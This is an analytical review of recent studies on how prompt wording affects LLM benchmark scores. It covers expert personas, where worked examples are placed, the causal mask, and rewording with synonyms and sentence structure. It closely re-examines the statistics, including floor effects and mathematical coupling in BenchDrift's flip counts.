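Telling a model that it is an expert is one of the most common prompting tips, but recent studies disagree about whether it helps with factual questions. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) reports the most negative results. MMLU accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one. But expert personas improved scores for writing and extracting information from text, and a "safety monitor" persona made models refuse more harmful requests.

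Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona pushes the model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts. As evidence, they report that personas lowered MMLU scores more in models trained more heavily to obey the system prompt, a block of general instructions that comes before the user's message. This fits their explanation but doesn't establish it, because the models also differ in other ways. Placing the persona in the user's message instead of the system prompt made little difference to the Qwen and Mixtral models they tested, but more to Llama.

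In *Cognitive Enhancement*, Zhuang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared a plain prompt with one that named an expert in the question's subject, using MMLU and MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of MMLU. Naming the expert did almost no harm and helped larger models slightly. The four Qwen3 models they tested allow an unusually clean comparison of model sizes.

| Model | MMLU, plain | MMLU, expert | MMLU-Redux, plain | MMLU-Redux, expert |
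|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 75.6% | 75.4% | 75.6% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.2% | 78.2% | 76.4% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 82.2% | 82.4% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 84.1% | 85.6% | 83.4% | 85.2% |

The change grew with size on both benchmarks, even though the larger models had less room to improve. At 32B it was still below two points, and accuracy fell in 14 of the 57 MMLU subjects. Two models from other families, each with 7B or 8B parameters, gained or lost at most 1.5 points. Zhuang and colleagues argue that a role helps only when the model understands what such an expert would know, and that larger models understand this better. To test this, they gave Qwen3 4B fuller descriptions of the expert in subjects where the short prompt had lowered its score, and most of the losses shrank. But they had picked those subjects because the short prompt had lowered scores there, so almost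 any other wording would probably have done better.

The two studies' results may differ because they used different personas. Hu and colleagues designed their expert personas for the task categories of another benchmark and had a model write the descriptions. Zhuang and colleagues matched a brief role to each subject. The studies also used different models, so this explanation is only a guess.

*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test, covering nine open models from three families on 27 tasks with objectively correct answers. Depending on the model and the kind of expert, a persona helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks. The best case was Llama-3.1-70B with an expert chosen for each question, which improved on 37% of tasks and got worse on none. When told that it was an expert in a very narrow field, Gemma-2-27B got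 worse on 22% of tasks and improved on half as many. Results are also mixed for open-ended questions. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) tested 38 expert roles on 1,140 questions and found that plain prompts did better on conceptual questions in finance, law, science and technology.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues also gave models details that should not matter, such as "Your name is Gustavo" or "Your favorite color is green". Some of these lowered accuracy by almost 30 points. Their main measure takes the worst result among twelve names or six colours, which exaggerates the problem. If each name had a 2.5% chance of looking significantly harmful by accident, the worst of twelve would look harmful in up to about a quarter of tasks. But the effect was significant in 59% of tasks for Llama-3.1-8B, and irrelevant details also lowered accuracy on average.

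Model size had no significant effect on robustness to these details, or on the benefit from a fixed expert role for each task. Larger models did benefit more from expert roles chosen for each question, in line with the Qwen3 results. Telling the models that irrelevant details should not affect their answers made the two with at least 70B parameters more robust, but made the smaller ones worse.

A short, relevant expert role therefore seems to change factual accuracy by a few points at most, in either direction. That effect is too small to explain the largest changes in Malmqvist's table, such as the doubled harm from "sarcastic" in llama-3-70b's persona prompt. But it is about the size of the four reversals in the open models, so the added word "expert" could have contributed to those.

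### Moving a block of worked examples

Prompts often contain worked examples, which are questions shown with their answers. In *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, Cobbina and Zhou (2025) moved the same block of five examples between four positions: the start of the system prompt, the end of the system prompt, the start of the user's message (their default) and the end of that message, after the question. They tested ten open models from four families, with 1.5B to 72B parameters, on eight tasks, including MMLU, school mathematics and news summaries.

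They used two measures:

accuracy change = accuracy with the examples in a given place − accuracy with no examples,

prediction change = answers that differ from those with the examples in the default place / number of questions.

The second measure counts changes that cancel out in the first. When Qwen 1.5B sorted news articles by topic, moving the block from its default place changed up to 45.5% of the model's answers but lowered accuracy by at most 13 points. A summary counted as changed when its overlap with a reference summary shifted by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

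On MMLU, average accuracy was between 68.7% and 69.5% when the examples were in any of the three places before the question, and 45.2% when they came after it. The three earlier places did not differ significantly from one another, but each differed significantly from the last. Cobbina and Zhou report that the start of the prompt gave the most accurate and stable answers across their tasks, but they found no place that was best for every model and task, and they advise users to test placement themselves.

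The table shows the effect of moving the examples from just before the question to just after it. The summary scores measure overlap with the reference.

| Model | MMLU, before | MMLU, after | News summaries, before | News summaries, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 50% | 38% | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Qwen 7B | 69% | 41% | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Qwen 72B | 81% | 82% | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3 3B | 57% | 23% | 0.24 | 0.10 |
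| Llama 3 8B | 58% | 57% | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3 70B | 81% | 77% | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Cohere 8B | 93% | 5% | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Cohere 32B | 96% | 86% | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Mistral 7B | 46% | 29% | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Mistral 8x7B | 56% | 12% | 0.20 | 0.21 |

Cobbina and Zhou conclude that the advantage of early placement weakens as models grow, though not steadily. The summarization results support this in all four families. On MMLU, the largest Qwen, Llama and Cohere models lost far less accuracy than the weakest performer in their family, but Mistral 8x7B lost more than Mistral 7B. Those two differ in more than size, because Mistral 8x7B is a mixture-of-experts model. Qwen 7B also lost more than Qwen 1.5B, perhaps because the smaller model was closer to guessing and had less accuracy to lose.

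The largest shift in the study is Cohere 8B's fall from 93% to 5% on MMLU. Guessing would score far higher than 5%, so the model must usually have produced output that the script couldn't parse as one of the options. The 93% is also strange, since it puts an 8B model 12 points above Qwen 72B.

Answer format may explain much of the rest as well. With no examples, the ten models averaged only 33.6% on MMLU. Five examples can't teach a model law or medicine, so the jump to about 69% probably came mostly from showing it how to write the answer, which the instructions required in a particular data format. When the examples come last, the prompt ends on a question that already has its answer, and a model may continue the list or treat the task as finished. If so, larger models are better at working out what to do when the parts of a prompt come in an odd order, but putting the examples last doesn't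 necessarily make small models worse at the subject matter.

Two other results need the same caution. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, every model scored between 29% and 36% wherever the examples were placed. This is about what guessing among the three possible answers would give, so the stable accuracy is not evidence of robustness. In school mathematics, replies were scored by how many words they shared with the reference solution, and Llama 3 70B scored 41.9 with late examples instead of 12.1. A closely related Llama model solved 97% of such problems in Schreiter's experiment, so the low score probably reflects how the model wrote its answers.

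Late placement also worked well for the larger models in a test with very long prompts, where models summarised book chapters with five examples in the prompt. Llama 3 70B and Qwen 72B produced their best summaries with the examples at the end, while Llama 3 3B and 8B produced their worst there. In this test the best position depended on model size, and the large models were still sensitive to position.

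### How looking only backwards makes order matter

Prompt order matters partly because of how language models process text. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers and revises these numbers in a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates a token's numbers using information from other tokens. In most language models, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains, this information can come only from the token itself and the tokens before it. Developers impose this restriction, called the causal mask, because they train the model to predict the next token, which would be trivial if the model had access to later tokens.

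Take the question of which animal does not lay eggs, and add a passage saying that dogs give birth to live young. If the passage comes first, the model can use it when it forms its representation of the option "dogs". If the passage comes after the options, that representation contains nothing from the passage, and later tokens can't go back and change it. In symbols, the representation of token *t* is

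*h*(*t*) = *f*(*x*(1), …, *x*(*t*)),

where *x*(1) to *x*(*t*) are the tokens up to that point. The model can still combine the passage with the options, but only in the tokens that follow both of them. If it must answer at once, that leaves very little text in which to do it.

In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) gave 21 models with 0.5B to 9B parameters four reading tests, placing the passage either before or after the question and options. Average accuracy was 69.3% with the passage first and 54.5% with the passage last. Accuracy with the passage last was almost the same as with no passage at all.

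They then tested two other explanations. If the models did worse only because the order was unfamiliar, worked examples in that order should have helped a lot, but five of them raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. If the models could no longer retrieve the options by the end of the passage, they should have had trouble repeating them, but they repeated 94.7% correctly with the passage last and 93.5% with the passage first.

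The best evidence for the causal mask comes from changing what the options can draw on:

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Passage first, but options blocked from drawing on it | 69.3% | 42.5% |
| Passage last, with option representations copied from the passage-first prompt | 54.5% | 60.5% |
| Passage last, with the options repeated after it | 54.5% | 62.8% |

All three changes move accuracy in the direction the explanation predicts. But the repairs recover only six to eight of the 14.7 points, so part of the gap has another cause or needs a more thorough repair. Blocking also lowers accuracy well below the passage-last score, perhaps because it creates a situation that did not occur in training. Letting models reason step by step before answering cut the gap by about half, to 7.5 points. This makes sense because the reasoning tokens come after both the passage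 and the options and can draw on both.

Ok and Lee also compared different kinds of model. Older models such as BERT, which use context from both directions, had a gap of 0.02 points, but they seem to have been close to guessing, which would hide any gap. The result for Dream is more convincing. This 7B model can use context from both directions within a block of text, and it had almost no gap. FalconMamba-7B, which does not use attention but still processes text from left to right, had a gap of 18.5 points. The problem therefore seems to come from one-way processing in general.

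The causal mask does not explain every detail. The gap was 22.4 points when the correct answer was option A and 9.9 when it was D. With the passage last, the mask hides it equally from all four options, so something else must favour D, such as its nearness to the passage or a tendency to choose D when unsure. Ok and Lee also report larger gaps for longer passages, but neither of the two tests with short passages left much room for a large gap, because models scored 87% on one even with the passage last and at most 39% on the other.

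Greater scale does not remove the restriction. When it had to answer without reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model, scored 87.4% with the passage first and 75.5% with it last. Step-by-step reasoning cut this gap from 11.8 points to 2.0, a much larger reduction than in the small models. One model can't establish a trend, especially since the scoring method was different, but the result suggests that more capable models are better at working around the restriction when they can reason step by step.

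The causal mask also gives early tokens extra influence. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows why this builds up over layers. Suppose a prompt has three tokens, and at each layer every token becomes an equal average of itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, the third token contains one third of each, but the second token is already half made of the first. After the second layer, the third token is therefore 61% first token, 28% second and 11% third. Real models learn unequal weights, so this only illustrates the tendency. Many models are also built to favor nearby tokens, which partly offsets the early tokens' advantage. Words at the start and end can therefore both have an advantage, and we can't tell from the theory alone which is stronger in a given model.

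### Do the two experiments conflict?

Malmqvist found stronger effects when an instruction came last, while Cobbina and Zhou found that worked examples helped more when they came early. These results are compatible because Malmqvist measured how far a word moves accuracy in either direction, and Cobbina and Zhou measured how much the examples improve it. A late instruction can have a strong effect and still lower accuracy, as "sarcastic" did.

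The causal mask may be one reason for the difference, because it lets examples influence how the model represents a question only if they come before it. An instruction about tone or style mainly has to influence the reply, so it may lose little by coming after the question, and it gains from being right before the reply. Closeness to the reply could also explain some of the failures with late examples, if the end of the prompt has too much influence on what the model writes next. Neither experiment tested these explanations directly. A researcher could do so by moving a style instruction and a block of examples separately, with the same models and questions.

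The two experiments gave different results on model scale. In most model families, placing examples late reduced performance less in the larger models. Adjectives had larger effects when placed late in all three of Malmqvist's open models, including the two largest, though the models come from different developers, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of size. Both experiments tested a 70B Llama 3 model. It lost only four points on MMLU when the worked examples moved from before the question to after it, but the combined loss from its five adjectives rose from about 2 points to about 41 when they were moved the same way. A trend with model size that holds for examples may therefore not hold for instructions.

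## Synonyms and sentence structure in 23 models

Malmqvist, like Cobbina and Zhou, changed only the text around the benchmark questions. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) reworded the questions themselves. They made one version with synonyms and another with different sentence structure to find out which change lowers a model's score more.

They tested 23 models. The 17 open ones range from Gemma 3 270M, with 0.27 billion parameters, to Qwen3 235B, and the other six are commercial models from OpenAI and Google. All of them answered without worked examples, on three benchmarks:

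- MMLU, with 15,858 multiple-choice questions.
- SQuAD, a reading test in which the model copies the answer out of a Wikipedia passage. Kostić and colleagues used a sample of 1,000 questions.
- AMEGA, a set of 135 open questions about 20 clinical cases written by doctors. A language model marks the replies against 1,337 criteria drawn up for the cases, and the highest score for a case is 50 points.

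### How the rewording worked

A compressed copy of Llama-3.3-70B rewrote each question with synonyms. It was told to preserve the meaning and any technical terms, and to return the new text with a list of the replacements. On SQuAD, it also had to leave the answer's words in the passage unchanged, because a tested model that copied a synonym from the passage would be marked wrong.

To change a sentence's structure, a grammar-analysis program first found the subject, object and other parts of its main clause, and a set of rules determined which of eight changes would fit. For example, a sentence can become passive only if it has a subject and a direct object, the subject is not "it" and the main verb is not "have". Other changes turn passives into actives, move a question word, or replace "gave him the drug" with "gave the drug to him". If several changes fitted, the program picked one at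 random. Llama then made the change.

Kostić and colleagues illustrate both procedures with an MMLU question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow. The correct answer is D.

| Part | Original | Synonyms | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | Abraham Maslow proposed the idea that some motives are more imperative to survival than others. | Abraham Maslow proposed the concept that some motivations are more crucial to existence than others. | The idea that some motives are … than others was proposed by Abraham Maslow. |
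| Question | Which of the following approaches expresses this? | Which of the following methods expresses this? | This is expressed by which of the following approaches? |
| A | Homeostatic regulation | Equilibrium regulation | Unchanged |
| B | Goal-setting | Objective-establishing | Unchanged |
| C | Expectancy-value | Anticipation-benefit | Unchanged |
| D | Hierarchy of needs | Ladder of necessities | Unchanged |

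### Synonyms cost more, above all on MMLU

The table below shows SQuAD drops in F1, a score from 0 to 100 that gives partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one. The significance counts for SQuAD use exact matches instead.

| Benchmark and change | Average drop | Models with a significant drop | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, synonyms | 7.72 points | 22 of 23 | 0.98 |
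| MMLU, structure | 1.64 points | 19 of 23 | 0.99 |
| SQuAD, synonyms | 3.38 points | 21 of 23 | 0.93 |
| SQuAD, structure | 2.72 points | 17 of 23 | 0.87 |
| AMEGA, synonyms | 1.25 of 50 | 9 of 23 | 0.89 |
| AMEGA, structure | 0.54 of 50 | 5 of 23 | 0.87 |

Synonyms lowered the average score more than structural changes did on all three benchmarks, but the difference is large only on MMLU. On SQuAD it is two thirds of a point, and the two smallest Gemma models lost more from structural changes than from synonyms. A few scores rose slightly after a structural change, but none significantly.

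The significance counts come from McNemar's test, which compares the number of answers lost, *L*, with the number gained, *G*. The usual statistic is (*L* − *G*)² / (*L* + *G*), so the test ignores questions whose result stayed the same. With almost 16,000 questions, it can detect very small effects, such as Llama 3.2 1B's 0.9-point loss on MMLU, which was significant at the 0.001 level. The 22 significant results are not independent, because every model received the same rewritten questions, and any question that Llama spoiled in rewriting was spoiled for all of them.

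The last column of the table gives Kendall's rank correlation, which is based on how many pairs of models stay in the same order after the rewording. With 23 models there are 253 pairs, so 0.98 means that two or three pairs swapped places, and 0.87 means that about 16 did.

The ranking on MMLU barely changed, even though scores dropped most there. The 18 models that started above 60% all lost between 7.6 and 10.2 points, so the gaps between them stayed roughly the same. On SQuAD, GPT-4.1 Nano fell from 8th to 12th place with synonyms, and GPT-OSS 120B rose from 14th to 9th with changed sentence structure. Kostić and colleagues conclude that rankings on complex tasks are brittle, but the result supports a narrower claim, that one wording can't rank models whose scores are very close. Five models, including GPT-4.1 Nano, had original F1 scores between 88.9 and 89.7, and one point of F1 is worth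 only ten questions in a sample of 1,000.

Structural changes also altered the models' SQuAD ranking more than synonyms did, even though they lowered scores less on average. They seem to affect models less evenly. Which kind of change matters more therefore depends partly on whether one cares about scores or rankings.

### "Ladder of necessities" is not the name of a theory

Kostić and colleagues describe both sets of rewordings as keeping the meaning, but the Maslow example casts doubt on this for the synonyms. "Hierarchy of needs" is the name of Maslow's theory, and recognising that name is most of what the question tests. Someone who knows the theory can probably work out that "ladder of necessities" refers to it, but that is a different and harder task. The synonyms also replaced the names in the wrong options. "Expectancy-value" is an established theory of motivation, which a reader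 could recognise and rule out, but "anticipation-benefit" isn't the name of anything.

Llama was instructed to preserve technical terminology but evidently didn't in this example, which was meant to show the method working. The study reports no human check of the rewordings, so it's unclear how many of the MMLU questions have this problem. Some of the 7.72 points may be due to information that the rewriting removed.

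The results on SQuAD suggest the same. The procedure protected the answer's wording there, and the gap between the effects of synonyms and structure was 0.7 points, compared with 6.1 on MMLU. This is only suggestive, because the two datasets differ in other ways. For example, the SQuAD passage contains the answer, so a model needs to recall much less. A cleaner test would replace words in the MMLU questions but leave the four options unchanged.

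In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) reworded only the answer options. They scored models by the probability of each option's text, so the results depend directly on how familiar the wording is. For each option, they had another language model write up to five alternatives, then used the wording to which the tested model gave the highest probability. Doing this only for the correct option raised a 1B model's accuracy on a set of school science questions by about 8 points, and doing it only for the wrong options lowered accuracy by about 12.

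Part of that swing comes from the selection method, since picking the most probable of six wordings can't lower an option's probability. When every option received its best wording, the MMLU accuracy of the 1B, 3B and 8B English models changed by only about one point. The models tended to assign higher probability to established terms than to descriptions, such as "Streak test" over "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile". If models generally rely on such terms, replacing them with improvised phrases should do more harm than replacing ordinary words.

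Janeiro and colleagues also showed that wording can matter when knowledge is the same. They trained one 1B model on English text and another on the same text machine-translated into Spanish and back. With the usual scoring, the first model was 2.3 points better on the science questions and 4.4 points better at choosing how a short text continues. When each option was scored by its best wording, the first gap shrank to 0.1 points and the second slightly reversed. The double translation may have lost some facts as well as changing the style, but if lost facts were the main cause, the gaps should have remained after the scoring changed.

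A synonym can lower a score in at least two ways. It can remove information the question depends on, or it can keep the information but express it in words that were less common in the model's training data. The original wording may also have had an unfair advantage because models had memorised it.

### Synonym replacement often damages text

Other experiments suggest that automatic synonym replacement is a poor way to keep meaning constant. *Noisy Exemplars Make Large Language Models More Robust* (2023) reports that synonyms lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on school mathematics problems by 9.7 to 12.2 points, depending on the prompting method, while typing errors lowered it by only 3.4 to 4.4 points. The procedure replaced each word without regard to the words around it, which may have produced phrases that people rarely write.

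In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), a language model graded students' answers after various changes to the text. Replacing words with synonyms harmed the grading more than typing or scanning errors, while paraphrasing made almost no difference. The paper examines two correct answers that the model wrongly rejected after synonym replacement, and attributes such rejections to synonyms that changed the meaning or broke the grammar. A paraphrase also changes words, but it can adjust the rest of the sentence to fit them. This contrast suggests that much of the harm comes from replacing words without adjusting the sentence around them.

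Synonym replacement is especially likely to damage technical terms, because many of them also have everyday meanings. Schreiter's example is "cell", which has six senses in WordNet besides the biological one. A program that picks the wrong sense could put "cubicle" or "jail cell" into a biology question. Kostić and colleagues' method is better than a dictionary lookup because Llama received the whole question. Even so, replacing "goal-setting" with "objective-establishing" looks very much like word-by-word substitution.

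### Drug names as a cleaner test

The best evidence that a harmless change of words can lower scores comes from medicine, where a drug often has both a generic name and a brand name. In *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) replaced generic names with brand names, such as "acetaminophen" with "Tylenol". They started with 2,271 generic drugs from an official database. After several rounds of checking, a doctor chose one brand name for each of 525 drugs.

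Two doctors then read the altered questions and removed those in which the new name caused a problem, such as a brand that exists only as a cream when the patient in the question receives the drug intravenously. This left 726 four-option questions from two medical benchmarks.

Average accuracy across 23 models fell by about 4 points. Most of the larger models could match over 97% of the brand names to the generic ones when asked directly, so failure to recognise the names was not the main cause. Brand names are much rarer in training text. In one large public collection, the median generic name appeared about 137,000 times and the median brand name about 700 times. Gallifant and colleagues suspect that memorised test questions also contributed.

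Subtracting these 4 points from the 7.72-point drop on MMLU wouldn't show how much of that drop came from damaged questions, because the two experiments used different questions and models. Gallifant and colleagues also changed only drug names, whereas Llama replaced words throughout the MMLU questions. Still, the 4-point drop shows that synonyms can lower scores without changing a question's meaning.

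### How far the small effect of structure can be trusted

Kostić and colleagues take the gap between their two procedures as a sign that models rely more on familiar words than on an abstract grasp of grammar. That inference holds only if both procedures change the questions by about the same amount, and they didn't. In the Maslow question, the synonym procedure changed five words in the text and all four options, while the structural procedure made two sentences passive and left the options unchanged. The structural rules may also have left some questions entirely unchanged, and the study does not report what share. Such questions would lower the average effect of structure without showing that models are robust to it.

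The structural changes were also mild. English speakers use actives and passives all the time, so most common verbs probably appear in both forms in a model's training data. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) taught people and models an invented verb, "blorked", whose subjects were always white things and whose objects were always red things. The training sentences were all active. The models then did worse on passive sentences than on active ones. People did equally well on both, and the statistical evidence for no difference was strong.

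The models had apparently learned to use "blorked" in one kind of sentence without fully extending it to the other, so the small drop on MMLU supports only limited conclusions. Models may handle a passive better when they know the verb in that form than when they have to apply a general rule. They may also associate sentence patterns with particular topics during training, which a test based on common, interchangeable structures would largely miss.

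*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) reports the opposite order, with changes in sentence structure doing more harm than synonyms. Alkaeed tested five models on 100 questions for each kind of change. GPT-3.5 gave a valid response 99.2% of the time with the original questions, 96.1% with synonyms and 94.2% with altered structure.

This is weak evidence against Kostić and colleagues, mainly because Alkaeed's procedure for changing structure also replaces medical terms with related ones and makes rearranging the sentence optional, so it can't separate the effect of structure from that of word choice. GPT-3.5 also did slightly better with altered structure than with synonyms on another of Alkaeed's measures, how closely a response resembles the reference answer. As before, the synonyms can change the meaning. In one illustration, "auscultation" (listening to sounds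 inside the body) becomes "stethoscope", the instrument used to do it.

### Do larger models lose more?

Kostić and colleagues correlated the drop in score from synonyms with the logarithm of model size, which treats each doubling in size as an equal step. The correlation was 0.84 on MMLU, so larger models tended to lose more points. It was −0.47 on SQuAD and −0.67 on AMEGA, so larger models tended to lose fewer. The correlations for changes in sentence structure were similar, at 0.72 on MMLU and −0.79 on SQuAD. They conclude that larger models are not generally more robust and that the effect of size depends on the task.

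The MMLU result has a simpler explanation, which is the floor effect. Only the part of a score above the 25% expected from guessing is at risk. Suppose a model knows a fraction *k* of the answers and guesses the rest. Its score is then

0.25 + 0.75*k*.

If a rewording makes a model lose a fraction *f* of the answers it knew, and it guesses those instead, its score falls by 0.75*kf*. Dividing this drop by the original score above 25%, which is 0.75*k*, gives *f*. The last two columns of the next table show *f*, calculated from the scores that Kostić and colleagues published. They did not report *f*.

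| Model | Original MMLU score | Drop with synonyms | Share lost, synonyms | Share lost, structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 38.8% | 2.7 | 20% | 6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.2% | 5.7 | 18% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.2% | 8.7 | 19% | 5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.5% | 9.5 | 18% | 3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.0% | 7.0 | 21% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 8.1 | 21% | 6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.4% | 9.3 | 17% | 3% |
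| Qwen3 4B | 66.0% | 9.7 | 24% | 4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 77.2% | 8.4 | 16% | 3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 85.5% | 9.4 | 16% | 3% |

When the loss is measured as a share of the points a model scored above guessing, the larger models no longer look more fragile. Llama 8B lost 8.1 of its 37.8 points, or 21%, while Llama 70B lost 9.3 of 55.4, or 17%. The share also fell from the smallest to the largest Qwen3 model, and it hardly changed in Gemma. In the three Mistral models, it fell from 21% at 8B to 18% at 24B and 17% for the largest.

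Two of the 17 open models have to be left out. Llama 3.2 1B scored 25.7%, less than a point above the 25% expected from guessing, so it had almost nothing to lose. Gemma 270M scored 13.3%, presumably because it often failed to name an option. Among the other 15, larger models tended to lose more points (correlation 0.73) but a smaller share of their score above 25% (correlation −0.74). This correction for guessing is rough, because Gemma's score shows that models can fall below 25% when they write out their answers.

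The original 0.84 also depends heavily on the weakest models. It falls to about 0.64 without Llama 1B, Gemma 1B and Gemma 270M, whose scores were already so low that they dropped by an average of only 1.1 points.

Damaged questions would also make larger models lose more points. Suppose the synonyms made one MMLU question in six unanswerable, and every model that had known the answer then guessed. A model that started at 85% would lose 10 points, and one that started at 55% would lose 5. The real losses were similar. Qwen3 235B started at 85.5% and lost 9.4 points, while Gemma 4B started at 57.2% and lost 5.7. A strong correlation between size and lost points can therefore arise when no model is more sensitive than another, although these figures don't prove that a sixth of the questions were damaged.

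The drug-name experiment invites the same correction. Gallifant and colleagues concluded that larger open models are more sensitive to the swap.

| Model | Original score | Drop with brand names | Share lost above 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 35.8% | 1.6 | 15% |
| Llama-2 70B | 53.7% | 4.4 | 15% |
| Llama-3 8B | 60.0% | 6.1 | 17% |
| Llama-3 70B | 76.6% | 6.9 | 13% |
| Qwen2 7B | 61.3% | 6.8 | 19% |
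| Qwen2 72B | 76.6% | 3.8 | 7% |

In both Llama families, the larger model lost more points than the smaller one, but about the same or a smaller share of the points it could lose. In Qwen2, the larger model lost less on both measures. Differences of a point or two may also be noise, since there were only 726 questions. Together, these results give little evidence that larger models are more sensitive.

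SQuAD and AMEGA have no comparable guessing level, since models have to produce an answer instead of choosing one. Larger models also tend to score higher on them, so expressing the drops as shares of the original score would increase the advantage of size. The AMEGA correlation is fragile, though. Calculated from the published, rounded figures, it is −0.55 for the 17 open models instead of −0.67, and only −0.31 without Gemma 270M. The evidence from SQuAD is steadier within model families. With synonyms, the drop in F1 shrank from 4.4 points for Qwen3 4B to 1.9 for Qwen3 235B, and from 4.4 for Gemma 1B to 2.9 for Gemma 27B. It was about 3.5 for both Llama 8B and 70B.

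The effect of scale differs much less across the three benchmarks after accounting for the floor. Larger models seem to lose a similar or somewhat smaller share of their correct answers when the wording changes. Comparisons within model families are imperfect because the three Llama models belong to different releases and the two larger Qwen3 models are mixture-of-experts models. Larger models also answer harder questions correctly, and rewording may change those answers more easily. If so, the shares make larger models look more fragile than they would on a common set of questions.

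The 0.84 is still useful for reading benchmark tables, because it means that replacing the standard wording of MMLU in this way takes more points off a strong model's score than off a weak one's. It can't show that a larger model is more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one, because it isn't calculated from individual answers. It also can't separate a model's sensitivity to unfamiliar words from the effect of losing terms such as "hierarchy of needs".

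## Answers gained and lost when problems are reworded

In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues at IBM (2026) separately counted the right answers lost and the wrong answers corrected when problems were reworded. Their program, BenchDrift, rewords each benchmark problem many times and records every time an answer changes from right to wrong or wrong to right. They concluded that the models that do best on a benchmark are the ones whose scores depend most on wording. Whether their data support this depends mainly on the denominator used to calculate the rate of lost answers.

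### How BenchDrift measures flips

Thakur and colleagues tested eight open models with 7B to 34B parameters on 500 problems from each of the benchmarks GSM8K, MMLU and MATH-Hard (a set of harder mathematics problems). They used Mistral Large to reword the problems, GPT-OSS-120B to discard any rewordings that seemed to change the correct answer, and Llama-3.3-70B to grade the tested models' replies. An average of 20.2 rewordings per problem remained, with more for MMLU than for the other two benchmarks.

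BenchDrift used 32 kinds of rewording. One GSM8K problem gives the thicknesses of four books on a shelf and asks for the total. One reworded version is more polite, and another turns the shelf into an art display in the reader's studio. Thakur and colleagues call the second a persona, but it changes the problem's setting rather than telling the model to answer as an artist.

They report three figures for each model and benchmark:

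- Reported accuracy is the share of problems that the model answers correctly in the original wording.
- Worst accuracy is the share that it answers correctly in the original wording and in every rewording.
- Best accuracy is the share that it answers correctly in at least one of these wordings.

It follows that

worst = reported − lost, and best = reported + gained,

where "lost" is the share of all problems that go from right to wrong under at least one rewording, and "gained" is the share that go from wrong to right. Phi-4 scored 93.4% on GSM8K, with a worst accuracy of 38.2% and a best of 99.2%. The gap between best and worst averaged 74.7 points over the 24 combinations of model and benchmark.

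The last column of this table is calculated from the published GSM8K scores.

| Model | Worst | Reported | Best | Points lost | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 38.0% | 94.8% | 99.0% | 56.8 | 60% |
| Phi-4 | 38.2% | 93.4% | 99.2% | 55.2 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.6% | 87.6% | 98.2% | 60.0 | 68% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 15.2% | 86.2% | 98.2% | 71.0 | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.8% | 82.6% | 97.4% | 63.8 | 77% |
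| Mistral-7B | 2.8% | 48.4% | 91.2% | 45.6 | 94% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.4% | 48.0% | 88.8% | 43.6 | 91% |
| Granite-34B-Code | 1.4% | 48.0% | 88.6% | 46.6 | 97% |

### Why the link with accuracy is partly built in

Thakur and colleagues subtracted the problems gained from the problems lost and found that this net loss had a correlation of 0.98 with reported accuracy across the 24 combinations. Wherever a model scored above 60%, it lost more answers than it gained, while net losses and net gains were equally common below 60%.

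A model can lose only answers it had and gain only answers it lacked, so much of this pattern is arithmetic. Suppose every model loses the same fraction *f* of its right answers and gains the same fraction *g* of its wrong ones. For a model with accuracy *A*,

net loss = *fA* − *g*(1 − *A*) = (*f* + *g*)*A* − *g*.

This is a straight line, so the correlation with accuracy would be exactly 1 even though all the models were equally sensitive. If *f* and *g* are both 0.8, a model that scores 90% loses a net 64 points, and one that scores 20% gains a net 48.

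Statisticians call this problem mathematical coupling, and researchers in other fields have argued over it. *Proportional Recovery After Stroke* recounts the usual demonstration, in which *X* and *Y* are unrelated random numbers but *X* has a correlation of about −0.71 with *Y* − *X*, because *Y* − *X* contains *X*.

The slope of the line is more informative than the correlation. On average, the models lost 81% of their right answers and corrected 76% of their wrong ones. If every model had those same rates, net losses would rise with accuracy at a slope of about 1.57. Thakur and colleagues found a slope of only 1.08. The stronger models tended to keep a larger share of their right answers and to correct a larger share of their wrong ones.

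### What to divide the losses by

When GSM8K problems were reworded, GPT-OSS-20B lost 60% of its right answers and Mistral-7B lost 94%. GPT-OSS-20B, the stronger model, fell by more points (56.8 versus 45.6) because it started with a higher score. Its gap between best and worst results was narrower than Mistral-7B's, at 61 points versus 88.

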